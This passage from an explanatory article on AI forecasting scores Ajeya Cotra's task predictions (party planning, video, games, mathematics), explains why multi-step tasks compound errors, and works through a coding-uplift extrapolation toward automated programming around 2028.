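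| Organising | A child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video | Close | A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Designing games | A trashy two-hour visual novel | Probably met | An excellent game that lasts ten hours | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

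If the party and video forecasts count as unmet and the paper forecast as met, the ten forecasts have a Brier score of 0.22. If the party forecast also counts as met, the score improves to 0.16, which a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities. Both figures are provisional because the year isn't over.

Cotra forecast the overall level of AI to within a few months but got the order of two of the most concrete tasks wrong. She thought AI was four times as likely to organise a child's party as to write a paper for a top mathematics journal. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but she could find no documented case of an AI organising a party from start to finish. She counts the paper task as met "in spirit", since the remaining doubt is whether an AI can explain its results well enough to write them up alone.

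The party is probably difficult because it has so many steps. Suppose it takes 30 steps, such as sending an invitation or ordering the cake, and any uncorrected mistake spoils it. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time would succeed with probability

$$0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$$

A wedding with 300 such steps would almost never succeed. For a 90% chance of success, the AI could make no more than about one mistake in 285 steps for the party and one in 2,850 for the wedding. Real organisers notice and fix most of their mistakes, so these thresholds are too strict, but nobody knows by how much. No benchmark score shows how often an AI will notice a mistake such as ordering the wrong cake.

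Cotra also notes that she chose the tasks on her list partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her conclusion that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted may therefore not apply to messier work.

### Why forecast tasks at all?

Hardly anyone can use a forecast of the index alone, even if this record makes it seem the sensible thing to predict. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know what software will be able to read, and what regulators will let it read, by the time the trainees qualify. Levy and Murnane were trying to tell schools which skills to teach, and a forecast of computing power would not have helped. Grace said, in defence of the AI Impacts surveys, that people who make such decisions can't avoid guessing.

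Some task forecasts are also much better than others. The Olympiad problem had a date six months away and an official marking scheme, so when AI systems got perfect scores in July, the result was clear. The party had no test, and the two AI models that helped Cotra with the grading graded it differently. She could have avoided this by specifying, say, five real families and a fixed budget. Short deadlines also help, because the forecaster can start from what the best systems can almost do now. Waymo's promises about new cities a year ahead were good for the same reason.

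For longer forecasts, it helps to extend a measure that is close to the task. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried this with "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that programming would be fully automated at an uplift of about 20. The wait is

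$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months.

The forecast's weak point is now its starting value for uplift, which is how much AI already speeds up programmers. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but thought its result was too low. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029. Researchers can narrow this wide range by timing more programmers with and without AI. But no experiment available today can show what time horizon a fully automated programmer would need.
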